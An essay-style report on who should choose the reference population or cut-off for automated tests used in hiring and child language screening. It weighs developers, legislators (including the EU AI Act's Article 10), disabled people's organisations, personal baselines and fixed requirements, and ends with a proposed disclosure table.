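Automation may make structured interviews cheaper. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an AI or human interviewer. Human recruiters made the decisions in both groups. Applicants the AI interviewed received 12 per cent more job offers, and more of them were still in the job a month later. This is the best evidence so far that an automated interview can help applicants, though they did not report results for disabled people.

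A prejudiced interviewer affects the applicants to one firm, while Aon says it gives more than 30 million assessments a year, so someone who does badly on its test may face it again at the next employer. However, a publisher that finds a bad question can remove it everywhere at once.

A test can also have standard content without requiring everyone to respond in the same way. An interviewer hiring a manager could ask every candidate how they would handle two employees who want the same week off, and score the answers against the same list of points. A deaf candidate could answer in sign language through an interpreter and be scored against that list too.

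## Who should define the baseline

At present, the company that makes a test usually decides whom to compare test takers with. Legislators, courts or organisations that represent test takers could decide instead. Test scores could also measure people against their own earlier results or a fixed requirement, rather than against other people.

The best choice may depend on what the score is used for. In one hypothetical case, a school uses software to test the language of a five-year-old girl whose teacher is worried about her. A low score leads to a full assessment by a therapist, and perhaps to weekly help. If the score is wrong, she loses an afternoon and the therapist corrects the mistake. In another hypothetical case, a man applying to drive a lorry takes an online personality test, and a low score for sociability ends his application without explanation. A mistaken score loses him the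 job, and the firm never finds out because it never sees him drive.

### Test developers and professional bodies

Developers are at least competent to choose the baseline. Most judges and members of parliament would not notice that a norm table has only 21 people in one row, or that a scanner correction is based on the wrong hospital. Professional bodies such as the American Educational Research Association (AERA) also write detailed rules for norms and revise them as methods change.

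Technical skill does not tell a developer which mistakes are worse. A statistician can calculate how many more impaired children a test identifies with a particular norm sample and how many other children it mislabels, but not whether the additional diagnoses justify the errors. Developers also want to sell tests, and a company that sells one personality test for every job has little reason to ask whether lorry drivers need to be sociable.

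Developers can reply that they do not have to settle this, because they can publish norms for several populations, with the sensitivity and specificity at each cut-off, and let the user choose. That is a good answer when the user is a therapist, who has the training to choose and works for the child. But a recruiter works for the employer and may pick whichever norms produce a shortlist of convenient length. Leaving the baseline to developers therefore suits tests that a qualified professional interprets alongside other evidence, such as the girl's test but not the driver's.

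### Legislators, regulators and courts

An employer loses little by rejecting a good driver, since another applicant will take the job. A law can require the employer to consider the rejected driver anyway, and a court can hear the driver's case if the employer doesn't.

The European Union's AI Act, which treats hiring software and some education software as high-risk, has a rule that bears directly on the choice of comparison group. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, developers must train, validate and test high-risk systems on data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The data must have statistical properties suited to the people the system will score, and must take account of the setting where customers will use it. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure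 and represent.

This would rule out some bad choices. A developer could hardly defend selling a test to Portuguese warehouses if all its data came from American students. Harder choices would remain open. The girl's test is for children whose teachers are worried about them, so a sample that represents the children it scores would include many impaired children. But for finding impairments, Peña and colleagues recommend a sample of typical children. A developer could probably defend either sample, because Article 10 ties representativeness to the system's purpose.

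The data used to train a hiring model may perfectly represent an employer's best staff, but applicants may still have no good reason to resemble them. The duty to state assumptions is more useful here, because the developer would have to write down that supervisors' ratings represent the ability to do the job, and a regulator could then question that. The Act's preamble, in a passage quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies the same quality standards to the labels in the data, and a supervisor's rating is a label.

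Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data, or only testing data for systems that involve no training. It arguably doesn't cover a norm sample used only to turn a finished score into a percentile. It also doesn't require developers to show their assumptions to the people they score.

The strongest objection to relying on legislators is that they are slow. The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days before that date the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. The rules will now apply to hiring and education systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

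One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one standard, on quality management. Developers therefore still have no official standard for what counts as "sufficiently" representative. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only gave Brussels more time.

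Delay matters less when a law sets out who must prove what and leaves the details to individual cases. The 1971 rule in *Griggs* that a test must measure what the job needs works as well for an online personality test. Laws that fix the comparison itself tend to become outdated. Some American states set cut-offs for special education that don't match the accuracy figures of the tests schools use. Legislators are therefore best placed to help the driver, by making the employer justify the test. They can help the girl more by guaranteeing her a full assessment than by choosing her cut-off.

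### The people who take the test

Disabled people often know things about a trait that developers and legislators don't, such as that rocking helps someone cope with noise. They also suffer most from mistakes about it. For these reasons, Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires governments to consult disabled people closely, through their organisations, on decisions that concern them. The EU and all its member states have joined the convention, according to European Parliament Research's *Understanding EU policies for people with disabilities* (2021). The United States has signed it but not ratified it.

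In *General comment No. 7* (2018), the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities explains that the duty to consult means officials should give priority to the views of disabled people's organisations on matters that directly affect disabled people, and must explain how they took those views into account. If officials think a decision needs no consultation, they have to prove that it would not affect disabled people disproportionately. In a country that has joined the convention, an education ministry that sets a language cut-off for special help clearly has to consult. Because the convention binds governments, the company that makes the driver's personality test does not have to consult, but a government drafting a law on hiring tests would.

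Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) is a voluntary standard for organisations that build or use AI. It mainly addresses "statistical discrimination", the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average. The standard states that proportional representation in the data cannot remove this harm, and the arithmetic supports this. The fluency software gave the woman who stammers a deviation score of +2.0. If its norm sample contained nobody who stammers and the developer added such people in proportion to their share of the population, about one in 100, her score would fall only to +1.9.

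The standard therefore relies on choice as well as better data. Under it, organisations must not subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent and an equivalent alternative. Anyone affected by a decision can ask for a process without AI, or for a person to check the result, so an autistic applicant could do this without disclosing a diagnosis. The alternative is not always better, since human interviewers also tend to dislike autistic speakers on first meeting them. For the girl, the alternative to the software is a therapist with a waiting list, and it would be hard to make that as quick.

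Disabled people also help decide whether a dataset suits a purpose. The standard gives the example of face images from 100,000 people, more than 90 per cent of them without disabilities. An airline could use these images to help flight attendants check passports, if the attendants can identify a passenger themselves without delay. A company could not use them to control a building's door with no human oversight.

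The Inclusive Design Research Centre, at OCAD University in Canada, publishes a list of 14 risks that AI poses to disabled people, such as systems that flag unusual behaviour as fraud and a tendency to dismiss harm to disabled people as statistically insignificant. The centre's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems Standard* states that the centre drafted the Canadian standard and that its director chaired the committee that finished it, so the list is not an independent second opinion on that standard.

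The Inclusive Design Research Centre recommends reporting a system's accuracy for the group it serves worst. Suppose software transcribes interview answers correctly for 95 per cent of 9,950 hearing applicants and 40 per cent of 50 deaf ones. Its overall accuracy is 94.7 per cent, and fixing the problem completely would raise that by only 0.3 points. The failure is therefore easy to miss unless accuracy for deaf applicants is reported separately. But the centre concedes that breaking results down by disability does not protect someone who differs from every group in the data, and it recommends not relying on AI for such people.

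People who take a test have an interest in the result, which is a good reason to give disabled people's organisations a vote on the baseline instead of sole control. An organisation that helps to choose the cut-off for support, for example, has a reason to choose a generous one, which leaves less money for other things. Publishers, employers and ministries have interests too. Disabled people's organisations have most to contribute where a system decides which traits count as problems, as autism assessments and therapy apps do. They know less about what a particular lorry firm needs, though they can spot a question that will screen out autistic drivers.

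### What happens when disabled people take part

Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *Cripping AI* that AI developers often limit disabled people to supplying training data or commenting on a finished system. Non-disabled people usually decide what the system is for and which answers count as correct. For instance, some researchers judge sign-language software against hearing interpreters instead of deaf signers.

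Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, gave disabled people a larger role. They asked 110 disabled people to mark insulting or patronising passages in short stories about people with their own kind of disability, explain the problem and rewrite the sentence. More than 100 other disabled people compared these responses with a language model's. This second group agreed equally with both but preferred the model's responses, which they found more consistent and easier to read, although they valued the emotional depth of the human ones.

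This does not show that a model can replace disabled people. The researchers told the human annotators to write in an objective tone, like a spell checker, and to leave out personal stories, which probably removed some of what they could have contributed. All the annotators had a university degree and some training in diversity or disability. The researchers also chose the definition of ableism in advance. The annotators could object to it, but none did.

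In Rizvi's dissertation, annotators also had some influence over the categories. Nine people labelled whether sentences from Reddit were hostile to autistic people. In a related study of the labelling process, annotators met to relabel examples together and simplified the researchers' labelling scheme.

Work on questionnaires comes closer to setting a baseline. In 2018, Helen McConachie and colleagues consulted autistic people and others in the autism community about the World Health Organization's quality-of-life questionnaire. They added nine questions on topics such as sensory difficulties and tested the expanded version with 309 autistic people. The consultation changed what the questionnaire measures, so autistic people can now report a poor quality of life for reasons the general version leaves out.

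Autistic activists have also tried to influence the diagnostic criteria. Steven Kapp and Ari Ne'eman described in 2020 how the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, which Ne'eman co-founded, lobbied the committee that wrote the autism criteria for DSM-5. The final text recognises that people may learn to mask their traits. The committee had other advisers, so it is hard to tell how much the network achieved. Any influence on the criteria also affects autism software, because developers train it to predict diagnoses based on them.

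Consultation can also inform general rules. Pereyra's *The Future of Work and Disability* describes a Canadian study group of fifteen people, many with experience of disability, who examined AI and employment with researchers and employment organisations. A report with the same title is in the Canadian standard's bibliography. The agency requires at least 30 per cent of the experts on its committees to have a disability, which means at least six people on this committee of 17.

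Six people cannot represent everyone with a disability. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities counts an organisation as representative only if disabled people lead it and make up a clear majority of its members. It warns that umbrella organisations cannot speak for individuals, and that charities which provide services may put their own interests first. Drafting records show that the status of parents' groups was one of the issues. The final text includes these groups where disabled people want their families' support, and says parents should help their children express their own views.

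Parents will have to do much of the talking for a five-year-old girl. Adults who grew up with a language impairment could describe what early help would have meant to them, but committee work is mostly reading and talking, which they find hard. The UN committee's answer is to provide support staff and documents in plain language.

Disagreement is normal within any group. In one of Smith and colleagues' stories, a blind woman feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of her coffee fills the room. A third of the participants in the second study called this ableist, so a majority vote would leave the sentence in. If three of ten autistic reviewers objected to a question in the driver's test, a vote would also keep it, but the objection would be a good reason to ask the publisher for evidence that the question predicts anything about driving. Annotators in Rizvi's work did not always agree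 even with their own earlier labels, so some of the disagreement is about difficult cases rather than values.

Pay is another problem. Disabled people's organisations often depend on volunteers, and the UN committee asks governments to cover their expenses and allow them enough time. The Canadian standard requires organisations to pay disabled testers fairly. The Inclusive Design Research Centre warns in its list that low-paid data work may exploit disabled people. Smith and colleagues paid $4.50 for a task that took about 18 minutes, or $15 an hour, with bonuses for people who needed longer. That is reasonable for a survey but low for expert advice, and a company would pay its lawyers far more to review the same test.

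People can also take part without having any effect. A company could invite twelve autistic people to try a finished interview tool, hear from all of them that it should not score eye contact, and sell it unchanged. Most of the Canadian standard's clauses on participation would allow this, because they require organisations only to seek input and feedback. A few are stronger, although no clause gives disabled people a veto. An organisation has to set its limits for unacceptable risk together with national disability organisations, and a neutral expert has to check a system before anyone buys it.

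### A person's own history

A within-person baseline avoids the question of who belongs in the comparison group. The 2026 framework for autism assessment combines this kind of baseline with a population score.

Even where earlier measurements of a person exist, they don't show how that person compares with others. Suppose the girl uses 100 different words during half an hour of play in September, when children of her age average 150, with a standard deviation of 25. By June she uses 130, but the average is now 190, with the same standard deviation. Her word count has risen 30 per cent from her own baseline, but her deviation score has dropped from −2.0 to −2.4. Her therapist needs both figures, because the rise suggests that she is learning and the lower score suggests that she needs more help.

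Collecting a personal history also takes work. As Tang and colleagues note, personalised systems often require disabled users to supply extra data and spend time adjusting the software, while everyone else can use it immediately. One could reply that a clinic can gather much of this data during ordinary appointments, and that people who control their own records may find the effort worthwhile.

An employer hiring a driver has no history for him, and even if it did, his personal progress would not show whether he is the best candidate. Keeping a baseline for each employee would mean monitoring them all, and anyone who became ill would stand out against their own past. Personal baselines suit long-term care, where a person wants to know about change and can stop the recording.

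### A fixed requirement

A fixed requirement suits the driver much better. The firm could require a lorry licence and have him drive a route, reverse a trailer and complete a delivery note. His result would not depend on how many other people can do these things or on how sociable he is.

One objection is that norms come back in when somebody writes the requirement. If the examiner marks ten manoeuvres and asks for eight, eight probably reflects what competent drivers manage. But people can check a requirement against its consequences, wherever it came from. If drivers who pass seven manoeuvres have no more accidents than drivers who pass eight, the firm should accept seven. Nobody can run a similar check on "more sociable than 60 per cent of adults" until somebody says what sociability is supposed to achieve.

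A fixed requirement can also be unfair if it specifies a method instead of a result. For example, the requirement "answers the phone clearly" excludes a deaf driver who could confirm deliveries by text message.

Fixed requirements are harder to write for the girl. A school might expect a five-year-old to follow a two-step instruction, but it chooses that age because most five-year-olds can. The school could instead help any child who cannot follow the lessons, whatever other children can do. This would be better because it measures the difficulty directly. It would still rely on a reference population, though, since whoever planned the lessons had typical five-year-olds in mind.

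### Whether one body can answer for both

| Who decides | The girl's language test | The driver's personality test |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Can choose the norm sample and publish the accuracy at each cut-off | Cannot know what each job needs |
| Legislators and courts | Can guarantee a full assessment | Can make the employer justify the test |
| Disability organisations | Can help decide which difficulties deserve support | Can identify questions that screen out disabled people |
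| Own history | Shows progress once help begins | Of little use for choosing between strangers |
| Fixed requirement | Hard to write without age norms | Fits best |

Having a single authority define the baseline has some advantages. Few officials understand norm samples, so spreading them across several ministries would be wasteful. One company may also sell the same software to clinics and employers. The AI Act applies one article to both hiring and education.

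A single authority would be wrong to approve one reference population or one cut-off for every use of a system. Suppose it approved a language test with norms that leave out impaired children. In Peña and colleagues' simulation, most of the children whom such a test flagged had no impairment. A school can correct these mistakes by sending every flagged child to a therapist for assessment. If an employer rejected every adult whom a similar test flagged, nobody would correct the mistakes. The authority might lower the cut-off to protect job applicants, but the school would then miss more impaired children.

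The authority could avoid this by judging each use separately, as the Canadian standard requires organisations to do with their data. It could also ask the same questions about every use, such as what the score is for and what happens to someone the system wrongly flags, but different people would have to answer them. For the girl's test, developers and therapists know most about which norms identify impaired children, while parents and adults with language impairments know most about what a child loses when the test misses an impairment. For the driver's test, the employer should have to show that the job needs the trait at all.

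So one body can make the rules for choosing a baseline, but it should not choose the baseline for both cases.

### What every system could disclose

Whoever chooses the baseline, the people it affects can object only if they know what was chosen. A minimum disclosure would need five entries, which the table illustrates for the two tests with invented details.

| | The girl's language test | The driver's personality test |
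|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,850 five-year-olds in English-speaking schools | 4,200 adults who applied for office jobs |
| Exclusions | Children with a language impairment | People who did not finish; nobody asked about disability |
| Date | 2024 | 2017 |
| Purpose | Finding children who need a full assessment, not grading severity | Comparing styles of work |
| Meaning of a deviation | About four in ten children below the cut-off have an impairment | Nobody has checked whether low scorers drive worse |

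The last entry matters most because it shows whether a score predicts something or is only unusual. A company would also find it awkward to print this entry beside a "Not Recommended" result.

AERA's *Standards* already require publishers to report most of this information to the people who buy and use tests, but not to those who take them. The Canadian standard goes somewhat further, requiring organisations to tell people which data trained the system, which labels and proxies it uses, what determines the decision and whom to contact about it. It does not require them to give the date of the norms or explain what a deviation means. The table contains no test questions or scoring formula and would not tell the driver which answers to give. This should ease any concern a company might have that disclosure gives away trade secrets or helps applicants cheat.

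Few applicants would read such a table, but a union, a journalist or a disability organisation could read it for them. The ACLU had to piece together much of its case against Aon from a technical manual and an applicant's memory of the questions.

Disclosure would not solve several problems. The driver may learn that nobody has checked the test on drivers and still have to take it, because he needs the job and other firms use the same test. A company can honestly describe a poor norm sample and keep using it. If a language model rates the applicant's warmth, the developer may be unable to name the reference population. An honest disclosure would then list it as "unknown", which should worry an employer but would not protect the applicant.

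Purposes also change after disclosure. The NFL settlement based payments on race-adjusted norms designed for clinical use, and someone might have objected earlier if the norms' purpose had been published.
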